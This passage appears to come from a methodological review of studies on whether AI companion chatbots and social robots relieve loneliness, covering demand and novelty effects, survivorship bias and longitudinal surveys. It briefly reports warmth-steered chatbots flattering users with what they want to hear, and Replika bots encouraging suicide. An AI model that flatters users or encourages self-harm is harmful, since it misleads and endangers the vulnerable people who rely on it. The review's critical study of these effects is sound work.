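Inattention may also explain the reassuring results. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) describes an objection from a researcher named Sood, who suspects that demand effects are absent online because people barely read the instructions. Mummolo and Peterson themselves found that many participants couldn't identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. A companion study needs attentive participants, and a comprehension check like the one De Freitas and colleagues used may select people who are also more alert to cues.

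Demand effects may also depend on the type of question. Answering "How lonely do you feel?" straight after a chat with a companion has an obvious connection with pleasing the researcher, unlike judging whether a fictional country deserves an airstrike. Many people also have no exact number in mind for their loneliness, so moving a slider from 34 to 28 may not even feel like exaggerating.

### Pushing participants both ways

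Researchers can't remove every cue about what they expect, but they can add a stronger one and see how much the answers change. De Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. In a task about sharing money with a stranger, for example, they told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected people to give less. If the added cues are stronger than the study's own, the answer people would give without any cues should lie between the two groups' results.

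These weak pushes produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups. A stronger version, which told participants that they would "do us a favor" by giving more, or less, produced a gap of 0.6. In an experiment that tested the same people before and after a strong push, about 65% complied, 30% didn't change and 5% did the opposite. People clearly can adjust their behaviour for a researcher's sake, but a hint about what the researcher expects usually has little effect.

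A companion trial could use the same method. After the chat but before the loneliness question, some people in each group would read that the researchers expect participants who see this page to report less loneliness than they normally would. Others would read that the researchers expect them to report more. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Group | Pushed to report less loneliness | No push | Pushed to report more loneliness |
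|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Comparison bot | 35 | 37 | 38 |

When participants aren't pushed to look more or less lonely, the companion appears to reduce loneliness by 37 − 28 = 9 points. The smallest plausible benefit is 35 − 30 = 5 points, from comparing companion users who were trying to look lonelier with comparison users who were trying to look less lonely. Reversing those pushes gives the largest, 38 − 26 = 12 points. Demand could therefore account for some of the 9 points, but not all of them. The researchers would still have to widen this range at both ends to allow for chance.

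The averages from the economic tasks give a rough idea of how much of the afterwards-only result of d = 0.40 demand could explain. If unpushed answers lie halfway between the pushed ones, the smallest plausible benefit is the measured benefit minus the gap between the pushed answers. Weak pushes would leave 0.40 − 0.13 = 0.27, most of the benefit. Strong pushes would leave 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so demand could explain all of it. The cues in a real study are probably closer to the weak pushes, but feelings may not respond to a push as gifts of money do.

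The extra groups needn't be expensive, because each participant can give both an ordinary answer and a pushed one. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results when they repeated a question at the end of the study with a push added.

The method is harder to apply to feelings than to money because it assumes that a push changes only the answer, not the true response. Telling a lonely person that she should feel better by now might actually cheer her up, and telling her the opposite might upset her. The range would then include some expectancy effect and might not contain the true benefit. It helps to give the push after the chat, so that it can't alter the conversation, and to word it in terms of what people *report*. Researchers should also explain the procedure to participants afterwards, especially to anyone who read that they would seem lonelier.

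A trial could study expectancy separately by varying what participants are told about the chatbot before the chat, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues did, and measuring loneliness as well as opinions of the chatbot. If describing the chatbot as caring lowered loneliness scores by much more than encouraging participants after the chat to report improvement could, they probably felt better and weren't just being polite.

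### Does a benefit from belief count?

A demand effect benefits no one, because the person feels as lonely as before. An expectancy effect is harder to dismiss. If a widower feels less alone on Sunday evenings because he believes that his AI companion cares about him, it would be odd to discount his improvement because he expected it. According to MIT News, Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that believing an AI is empathetic could help some patients.

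A company's claim that people feel less lonely after using its app can be true even if the whole effect comes from expectation, but a claim that its AI reduces loneliness because it understands users can't. Expectation also matters to anyone choosing between products, because a cheaper chatbot, or a soft toy with an equally encouraging introduction, might help just as much.

A benefit that depends on belief may be fragile. A widower comforted by a companion app could lose that comfort after reading a newspaper article about how chatbots work, even if the app hasn't changed. A trial in which a trusted university recommends the companion may therefore find a larger benefit than the same app would give someone who downloads it with misgivings.

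The more serious objection is about honesty, because a company might have to encourage people to believe that software cares about them in order to preserve the benefit. That belief can also cause harm. The MIT team warns that flattering descriptions of a chatbot could lead users to trust it too much and follow bad advice. Some placebo benefits may not require deception, since truthfully telling people that many users find a companion comforting can also raise their hopes. Researchers could test this by describing the companion to one group as a caring friend and to another as a program that predicts text and has no motives. A company could offer any benefit found in the second group without misleading anyone.

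The same reasoning applies to harm. Someone who has read that chatbots make people lonelier may feel worse after using one, because she sees her evening with it as a sign that she has no friends. Her distress is real and counts as an effect of companions, but it isn't evidence that the conversation itself harmed her. If she reports feeling lonelier only because she thinks the researchers expect it, the companion hasn't harmed her.

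## Whether the benefit outlasts the novelty

The fifth premise is that the benefit lasts, but many companion trials run for one session or a few weeks, while the product is still new to participants.

A novelty effect is a response to a product's newness that fades with use. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) distinguish this first response to a technology from the habits that remain once it is no longer new. The fading can take days or months, so *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) counts an interaction as long-term only if it continues after the novelty has gone.

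### What a fading benefit looks like

Suppose a researcher plots the benefit, which is the companion group's wellbeing score minus the comparison group's, over time. A novelty effect appears as a line that falls and then levels off, but three other processes can produce a similar line or hide the effect. The table gives invented points for all four.

| Pattern | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
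|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Habituation to warmth: warm chatbot | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Habituation to warmth: plain chatbot | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bored users drop out | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| A bond that needs time | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

With a novelty effect, the level at the end is the lasting benefit, here 3 points. It could also be zero.

Habituation to one trait means people tire of one feature, such as flattery, while still valuing the rest. To detect it, researchers need to plot one line for a version with the feature and another for a version without it. As people habituate, the gap between the lines shrinks, here from 4 points to 1.

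In the dropout row, nobody's benefit changes. Half of 100 users gain 8 points and half gain 2, so the average is 5. As the users who gain 2 leave, the average for those who remain rises to 8. Dropout can also hide a novelty effect, because if the most bored people leave first, the average may hold steady while everyone's benefit is fading. Long studies can lose many participants. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people at the start and reached 439 a year later.

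If a bond takes time to form, the line also rises, but because each person benefits more over time. Researchers can distinguish this from dropout by plotting only the people who stayed throughout. Their line will still rise if the bond caused the increase, but not if dropout did.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The best evidence on chatbots comes from Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations. They varied how "relationship-seeking" one model was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and shows an interest in getting closer to the user.

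A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. The team used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm and one distant, to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one middle layer made the warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The team multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions of the chatbot, from most distant to warmest.

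The researchers could have instructed the chatbot to be warm or cold, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked the model to change its manner, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, while the strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 90% completed the trial, and dropout did not differ between versions, so bored users dropping out can't explain much of the results. But the team paid participants by the hour, so the trial can't show whether they would have kept talking to the chatbot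 by choice.

### How much one session would overstate the lead

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The two warm versions scored 11 points higher than the two cold ones in the first session and 4 points higher in the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

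A little over half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the colder chatbots more. A simple novelty effect wouldn't explain this, because the novelty of chatting with an AI every day should have worn off in both groups. It looks more like people got used to warmth and slowly came to like a plainer manner. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the warm and cold chatbots, and the difference stayed stable all month.

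Kirk and colleagues put the reduction in the lead at 62%, so 38% of it remained. A study that stopped after one session would have overstated the lead at four weeks by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 2.6

It would have overstated the warm chatbots' own ratings by much less, about 3 points out of 100. Most of the error would be in the comparison between the two kinds of chatbot.

The lead may not stay at four points either. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, it would disappear after about 12 more sessions, or less than two and a half weeks of weekday chats. It could equally have been levelling off. The team fitted straight lines to the ratings, which can't show which was happening.

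### Mood, attachment and emotional health

An engaging chatbot doesn't necessarily improve wellbeing, so the mood ratings matter more. People who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after each conversation. Averaged over the month, the warm versions left them 2.5 points happier on a 100-point scale than the cold ones. The mood benefit shrank by 0.12 points per session with the warm versions, a little over 2 points in total, and by 0.04 points per session with the cold versions, which could be chance. These are separate tests within each group, so the evidence that the warm versions' lead shrank is weaker for mood than for engagingness.

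Over the same period, attachment was measured by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose in all groups by an average of 1.9 points a week, though people felt less understood over time. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good and the question meant something different, so it is weak evidence that a bond had been growing steadily.

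After four weeks, people who had used a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, by 5.8 points out of 100. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. One-session studies may therefore overstate how much people will like a companion and miss some of its effects on them.

For 23% of participants, liking for the AI fell while sadness at parting from it rose. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency, and estimate that one extra person showed it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The label seems strong, because even a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough to qualify.

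At the end of the month, users of the warm and cold versions did not differ in emotional health, a combined score for wellbeing, depression and anxiety (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval excludes any difference larger than about a quarter of what researchers usually call a small effect. For social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

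### What the trial leaves open

The 0.00 is the difference in emotional health between people who used warm AI and people who used cold AI. It would be zero even if both had helped or harmed people by the same amount. The trial did not randomly assign anyone to four weeks without AI, so it can't show whether daily chats with either kind are better than none.

Kirk and colleagues partly filled this gap with a second study of 1,506 people, who had one session and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. People who had discussed politics with a chatbot for four weeks ended up with slightly better emotional health than these people, by 0.09 standard deviations. Those who had discussed personal matters did not (0.01). But participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, and people willing to commit to a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up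 for one. A paid daily routine might also lift someone's mood whatever it involves. (The interval printed for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

The main trial randomised the topics of conversation. Emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse after a month of personal conversations than after a month of political ones (interval 0.01 to 0.11). The difference is tiny, but it goes against the idea that regularly confiding in a chatbot builds up a benefit. Perhaps discussing a problem every day keeps it in mind.

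In separate tests, steering the chatbot to be warmer also sharply increased its tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear, so people may have tired of the flattery rather than the friendliness. The model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, was already far smaller than the leading systems when the trial ran in spring 2025, and a model that converses better might stay interesting for longer.

In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, the relief from loneliness after each chat stayed stable from day two to day seven, which seems to contradict the finding that the mood benefit fades. This is good evidence against a novelty effect that vanishes after the first conversation, but it can't rule out one that fades more slowly. At the rate Kirk and colleagues found for mood, five more sessions would reduce the benefit by only 0.6 points out of 100, which would be very hard to detect in a trial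 of a few hundred people. Relief from loneliness may also fade at a different rate from the mood benefit.

### From Mitsuku to Replika

Earlier chatbots lost their appeal faster. In a study published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University asked more than 100 people, mostly students, to chat every other day for three weeks with Mitsuku, a four-time winner of the Loebner Prize for the best social chatbot. According to van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019), participants enjoyed the first conversation and found the chatbot funny, but were disappointed after a few more. It repeated itself, hardly remembered earlier chats and sometimes gave nonsensical replies.

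Fading novelty may not fully explain this decline. People were also discovering faults that a first conversation doesn't reveal, and a chatbot without those faults might have kept their interest. Memory alone probably isn't enough, though. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this made no difference to how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot.

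*Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse pattern. Thirty-nine people talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot, over video calls ten times in five weeks. As the weeks passed, they told the robot more about themselves, found its responses more comforting and reported feeling less lonely. Only one of the 40 people recruited dropped out, so dropout can't explain the improvement. Pepper mainly asked questions and listened, so people may have had fewer chances to notice its limits than they did with Mitsuku.

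The study is consistent with the idea that a bond takes time to form, but every participant talked to the robot, Pepper, so there was no group without it for comparison. The study randomized only whether Pepper's questions mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, loneliness also fell in the group that only completed surveys, so some or all of the improvement in the Pepper study may have had nothing to do with the robot.

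*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbot formed gradually, at very different speeds. A one-session trial would miss any benefit that depends on such a relationship. But interviews about closeness can't establish whether it improved anyone's life.

Familiarity can help and hinder the same person. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant felt better prepared in later sessions but reflected less because the robot had become predictable.

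### Robots that stay in the home

The longest studies are of robots in people's homes. Sung and colleagues gave 30 households in Atlanta a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and visited them over six months. The study shows clearly how novelty wears off, although a Roomba isn't a companion. After two weeks, most households reported having watched the robot for fun, and at six months hardly any did. One household had done 10 of the 11 activities on the researchers' list by the two-week visit, but at the last visit it ticked none of them, including cleaning.

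Karotz, a talking electronic rabbit that reads out the news and reminders, is closer to a companion. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, put it in Dutch homes and interviewed one person per household at six points. The number of interviews fell over the course of the study.

| Time after the robot arrived | People interviewed |
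|---|---|
| First day | 21 |
| 2 weeks | 18 |
| 1 month | 17 |
| 2 months | 13 |
| 6 months | 7 |

Participants said the novelty faded after a month and was gone after two. At two months, the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits, which de Graaf and colleagues attribute to those who had rejected it leaving the study. Talk of emotional attachment was most common at six months, but by then only a third of the original participants remained, probably the ones who liked the robot best.

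In a larger study, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf et al., 2016), researchers put 70 robots in homes for up to six months. Users' ratings dropped at first and rose later. The researchers attribute the rise to mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. That is plausible, but average ratings would also rise if dissatisfied users dropped out, unless every average covered the same households.

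In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, de Graaf and colleagues (2017) studied why people in 70 homes gave up using a robot. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to start using it, but useful for them to continue. Enjoyment in the first session may therefore be a poor guide to who will still be using a robot months later.

People can also stay attached to a robot they now use much less. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to 19 Toronto-area families four years after a study of Luka, a robot that reads picture books to young children. By the families' own estimates, use had dropped sharply after the first year, yet 18 of them still had the robot. In one family, a nine-year-old had cried "He's dead! We killed him!" when the battery ran out. Neither the number of families who keep a robot nor their hours of use measures wellbeing.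 The first would badly overstate how many families use the robot, and the second would miss what it means to them.

Even long studies often can't show how one person's response changes. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most research on robots in public places covers single encounters or pools data from different users, and that much of it predates robots that use language models to converse.

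### Eight months in Cornish care homes

In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022) report "no novelty effect" over eight months. They randomised eight care homes in Cornwall, England. Four received a robotic cat and a robotic dog in January 2020, to use as staff saw fit, and the other four received robots four months later.

At four months, staff ratings of symptoms such as anxiety, apathy and delusions had fallen by 9.58 points on a 120-point scale in the homes with robots and risen by 2.76 in the others. That gap is about one standard deviation of the changes, and several times the overall effects on mood and agitation in the largest PARO trial. A gap this big calls for caution, especially because the staff doing the rating knew which homes had robots, and the analysis treated residents as independent although the researchers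 had randomised whole homes. Of the 83 residents who took part, 20 died before the follow-up, 15 of them in the homes with robots. The team's enquiries suggested that the robots weren't to blame, but the survivors in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The claim about novelty rests on weaker evidence than the four-month scores. The pandemic put so much strain on the homes that staff did not repeat the scales at eight months, and they stopped keeping diaries of robot use after the fourth month. The only later evidence comes from interviews in which staff described continued use, and half the homes had had the robots for only four months. Residents answered too few of the loneliness questions for any analysis.

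A single measurement after the robots arrived can't show how the benefit changed over time. A benefit that halved after the first week could produce the same score at four months as one that never changed. Moyle and colleagues measured more often in their PARO trial, so they could see the moving seal's early advantage in residents' pleasure shrink.

Still, four months is twice as long as the Karotz owners took to get used to their robot, so if symptoms really fell, the novelty of the cats and dogs probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The lockdown might explain some of it, because the follow-up took place in May 2020, when residents had no visitors and a robotic cat may have mattered more than usual.

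Novelty can wear off for staff as well as residents. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) links lasting benefits from companion robots to continued programmes and staff training. If a benefit fades, the residents may have tired of the robot, or the staff may have stopped offering it. Researchers can find out which by recording how often each resident is offered the robot and how often they accept.

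## Surveys of people who already use AI companions

The sixth premise is that a result holds for the people who use AI companions. Most chatbot trials pay volunteers who weren't looking for a companion and who may respond differently from someone who downloads Replika after a divorce. Surveys of existing users avoid this problem, but their respondents chose to start using a companion, to keep using it and to answer the survey.

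People who already use AI companions are often very lonely. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and classed 43% of them as severely or very severely lonely. De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, did not select their participants for loneliness.

Real users also do things with chatbots that trials rarely include. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of the chat sessions from their 2025 survey of Character.AI users, and dark or illicit role-play in 31%. A trial in which people spend 15 minutes a day with a companion called Jessie can't show the effects of such role-play.

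A trial's average also includes people who would never choose a companion. If an app helps the tenth of the population who want one and does nothing for the rest, a trial on a cross-section of the public will find an average benefit only a tenth as large as the benefit to those who want one. It would dilute a harm in the same way. Several teams have randomised people to a companion, so *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* goes too far in arguing that this is neither practical nor ethical. But assigning companions does remove the user's own choice, which may be part of how they help or harm.

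### How a useless app gets good reviews

Suppose 1,000 people download an app that has no effect on anyone. Over the next month, 300 of them happen to feel better, 400 feel the same and 300 feel worse. People credit or blame the app for how the month went, so the ones who feel better are more likely to keep it. They are also more likely to answer when the company emails a survey to its current users.

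| How the month went | Downloaded the app | Still use it | Answer the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 300 | 180 | 90 |
| The same | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Worse | 300 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 115 |

In the survey, 78% of users say they feel better since they started and 4% say they feel worse. Among everyone who downloaded the app, the two groups were the same size. Nobody lied, and a larger survey would only give the same wrong answer more precisely. This is survivorship bias, which arises when researchers see only the cases that lasted. (The app reviews that De Freitas and colleagues analysed can have the same problem, although angry users sometimes leave a review on their way out.)

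Self-selection, meaning that people choose whether to use a product, can also make an ineffective app look harmful. Suppose 20% of adults are lonely, and 20% of lonely adults use a companion, compared with 5% of other adults. Half of users will be lonely, compared with 17% of non-users, even if the app has never made anyone lonelier.

### Thirty Replika users and suicide

Maples and colleagues collected their data in late 2021. They emailed people from a list of app users, accepted only students who had used Replika for more than a month, and gave each a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. The survey included a loneliness scale and 13 open-ended questions. The researchers then sorted the written answers by type of benefit.

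Their best-known result is that 3% of participants credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts. The abstract refers to this group's "suicidal ideation", meaning thoughts of suicide, while the results section describes the same group as 30 people who wrote that Replika had stopped them from *attempting* suicide. One of them thought it had "almost certainly" prevented their death at least once.

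The figure shows that some users believe Replika saved their lives, which is important enough to study properly. It doesn't show how often this happens among suicidal users, because the 30 people brought the subject up themselves and the paper doesn't report how many of the other 976 had ever been suicidal. Those 30 would be half of the users who had been suicidal if there were 60 in total, but only a tenth if there were 300. The true number could also be higher than 30, since others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

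The figure also doesn't show that Replika prevented 30 attempts. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and a user can't know what would have happened without the app. Replika also referred users to crisis lines if they typed words associated with suicide, so some of the help may have come from a person on the phone. And the survey couldn't count any attempts that Replika may have contributed to, because it excluded anyone who had stopped using the app within a month and couldn't include anyone who had died.

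The more ordinary results are less impressive than they look because this design strongly favours satisfied users. About 63% of participants described at least one benefit, but 37% described none, even though all of them had used the app for over a month. Outside the group of 30, 23% wrote that Replika had encouraged contact with other people, 8% wrote that it had replaced some, and 69% didn't say.

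Maples and colleagues acknowledge selection bias and call for further study before anyone draws conclusions, yet they also suggest that apps like Replika may make a difference in the lives of lonely and suicidal students. A review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, repeats the 3% figure without the caveat. It suggests that chatbots may work indirectly by relieving loneliness, but the survey didn't establish that they work.

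The main published criticism is 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*. It objects that the app changed considerably after 2021 and that the paper leaves out years of reports that Replika had pushed users into crisis. It also found that Replika had invited a user to take part in "an amazing study", which is not a neutral way to recruit. The company later promoted the results, and its founder discussed them on podcasts.

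Maples, the lead author, runs an educational AI company called Atypical AI, according to 404 Media. This gives Maples an interest in the wider field, but it isn't evidence of a stake in Replika. The original paper omitted its funding source. *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a seed grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

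The critics' evidence needs the same caution. 404 Media found several users of the discussion site Reddit who had posted screenshots of their Replikas encouraging suicide. The posts establish that this happened, which is serious for a product that lonely people rely on. But they can't be used to estimate how common it was, because people are more likely to post a shocking reply than a dull one.

### Do unhappy people choose companions?

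In the same survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but people who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing than people who used them for other things. The link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was stronger among the most intensive users. The researchers suggest that relying on a chatbot may replace the habit of turning to other people, or that people who already feel low may seek out AI companions and use them heavily. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

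Stanford HAI's own article about this research is titled *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The word "may" makes the title hard to call false, but the study measured wellbeing only once, so it could not show whether companions made anyone lonelier. People with fewer close ties were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was not detectably stronger for them.

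Results from other surveys differ even in the direction of the link. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, found that usage did not directly predict loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion use was linked to higher wellbeing, especially among very lonely people. The surveys covered different countries, products and measures, so they could all be accurate. But a newspaper that treats one of them as proof of harm has no good reason to reject the Japanese survey as proof of benefit.

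Researchers sometimes try to infer causes from a single survey. They propose a causal chain, for example that chatbot use reduces time with friends, which increases loneliness, and check whether the correlations fit it. The same correlations usually fit several other chains too. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* acknowledges that the direction of its chain was "set by theory rather than tested by the data".

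### A year with Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues' year-long study, published in September 2026, improves on a single survey because they followed up with the same people, reaching 439 of the original 1,182 Character.AI users. The paper's title says that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing "through lower human interaction".

An important strength of the study is that its analysis included the 108 people, out of 439, who had stopped using chatbots, with their use set to zero. The survey of Replika users by Maples and colleagues had no such group.

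Most of the 743 people were lost because the researchers couldn't contact them, not because they refused to continue. About 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, the site where the team recruits participants. Of the roughly 480 who were still active, more than 90% took part.

Still, heavier users and happier people were less likely to return for the second survey. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people at the start and 4.41 among the 439 at the end. Some of that difference arose because happier people were missing from the second survey, so it can't all be attributed to the app. The team adjusted for who returned, but accepts that the adjustment can't remove bias from things nobody measured.

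The main analysis asked whether people who used chatbots more at the start went on using them more, and whether that continued use went with lower wellbeing after allowing for wellbeing at the start. An estimate of this kind, called an indirect effect, is the product of two links. For intensity of use it was

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

where 0.42 is the link from earlier to later use and −0.08 is the link from later use to later wellbeing, both in standard deviations. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would therefore score about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route, or roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. The indirect effects for companionship use and for sharing personal information were about −0.02. Their p-values ranged from 0.025 to 0.048, and a fourth version, based on people's own ratings of how much they used chatbots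 for companionship, was not significant. None would pass a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

The direct links from use at the start to wellbeing a year later were also slightly negative, at −0.03 or −0.04, but none was statistically significant. These links matter most for judging cause and effect, because they are the only ones in which use clearly came first. The team measured later use, time spent with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. A person whose relationship ended in month ten might see fewer people, talk to a chatbot more and feel worse, and these changes would all appear in the analysis as support for the chain from chatbot use to unhappiness.

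One of Zhang and colleagues' own checks fits that concern. They replaced later use with various blends of earlier and later use, and the link with wellbeing stayed negative, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But the link weakened as the blend gave more weight to earlier use. That would happen if use had a real but short-lived effect, or if feeling bad led people to use chatbots more at the time.

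Lower in-person contact accounted for a little under 30% of the link between intensity of use and wellbeing, although according to the abstract it "mainly explained" the links between use and wellbeing. The part explained by time with other people was about −0.02, and the rest was −0.06. The proportions are about the same for the other two kinds of use. The larger part was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

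When the team excluded people who had quit using chatbots, the remaining link between heavier use and lower wellbeing became stronger, at −0.11, and significant. The same happened to the link between sharing personal information and lower wellbeing. If quitting restored people's wellbeing, the quitters should have been among the happiest, and including them should not have weakened the link between use and lower wellbeing. It did weaken the link, which counts a little against the idea that chatbots do harm and stopping undoes it. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may also have quit because of other troubles.

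### Which comes first?

With more than two surveys, researchers can test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use and whether chatbot use leads to loneliness, both of which can be true of the same person. If loneliness in January predicts chatbot use in May, lonely people may be turning to chatbots, and if use in January predicts loneliness in May, chatbots may be making people lonelier.

Folk and Dunn tested this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, given four months apart, and 979 answered all four. At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially.

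People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. This is good evidence for self-selection, which would make users lonelier than non-users in a single survey even if chatbots were harmless. Increased use also predicted greater isolation later. On the broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but increased use did not predict feeling less connected later.

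In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the mixed result by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use shouldn't change it much. That is plausible, but the effect on isolation could also be a chance finding. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Repeated surveys let researchers compare people with themselves over time. A shy man may always be lonelier than his sister and always use chatbots more, but that doesn't show whether chatbots affect him. If he becomes lonelier in the months after he increases his use, his shyness can't explain it, because it hasn't changed, but another change in his life might. Folk and Dunn asked about several such changes, including moving home and breakups. Breakups tended to reduce people's sense of connection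 but did not predict more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern. A slowly developing depression still could, by making someone first withdraw to a chatbot and later feel more isolated.

The study also covers more than companions. It counted asking a chatbot for advice on life decisions as social use, and most participants were not using chatbots socially. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who make up a large part of Replika's student users.

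### Reddit posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* uses Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. The researchers found Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", then collected everything each one posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They used software to estimate how many posts sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal.

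This is a quasi-experiment, a study that imitates a trial without random assignment. The team compared 1,984 Replika posters with three groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. They matched the groups on how much people had posted and the language they had used beforehand, including signs of loneliness and depression. They calculated a difference-in-differences, which is the change among Replika posters minus the change in a comparison group. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share.

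Lonely language was 63% to 106% higher among Replika posters than in the comparison groups, and suicidal language was 28% to 52% higher. Both kinds of post are fairly rare, so the difference-in-differences estimates were small, at 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points for lonely language and 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal language. Even a small rise in suicidal language could matter a great deal if Replika caused it.

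But the Replika posters' lonely language barely changed. It changed by 0.03 on average, while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups, so nearly all of the gap came from other people sounding *less* lonely. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern. If Replika posters usually sound lonelier than people who post about voice assistants, the best matches for them will be voice-assistant users who were having an unusually lonely year. The next year, many of those matches will return to normal while the Replika posters stay much as they were. The team checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

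It is also uncertain when each person started using Replika. The researchers used the date of the person's first post in a Replika forum, which may have come months after they downloaded the app, perhaps because something had gone wrong. If the analysis included posts from those forums, their conversations about feelings and relationships would appear only after that date, and the software might score them as lonely whatever the writer's mood. The comparison with people who post in ChatGPT forums only partly corrects for this, because they are more likely to be discussing work or code.

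### What an outage could show

Researchers can get closer to a trial with a natural experiment, in which something outside users' control changes their access to a companion. Suppose an app goes down for two days in one region. Loneliness didn't cause the users there to lose access, so if they were otherwise similar to users elsewhere, a difference in mood during those days is probably due to the outage.

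In 2023, Replika suddenly stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. 404 Media reported that many users felt they had lost a partner, and that moderators of the main Replika forum posted crisis hotlines. Because the change affected everyone at once, a comparison of users' wellbeing before and after it could confuse its effects with those of other events that month. A better study would compare people who had used Replika as a romantic partner with people who had used it only as a friend, or with users of a rival app. Replika soon restored the feature for some users, which could provide a second test if the company's choice of users was unrelated to how they felt.

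The timing of the Reddit study also makes its results harder to interpret. The study identified Replika users from forum posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, and some of the suicidal language may be a result of recently losing a companion rather than of having one.

A natural experiment of this kind measures the effect of losing a companion on existing users, which isn't the reverse of the effect of starting to use one. If people feel worse during an outage, the app may have been helping them, or they may have become dependent on it. Measuring mood for several weeks afterwards would help to distinguish these explanations. If users who stay away end up feeling better than they did before the outage, dependence is the more likely explanation. If they stay worse off than similar users who kept their access, the companion was probably helping them.

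## Who funds and runs the studies

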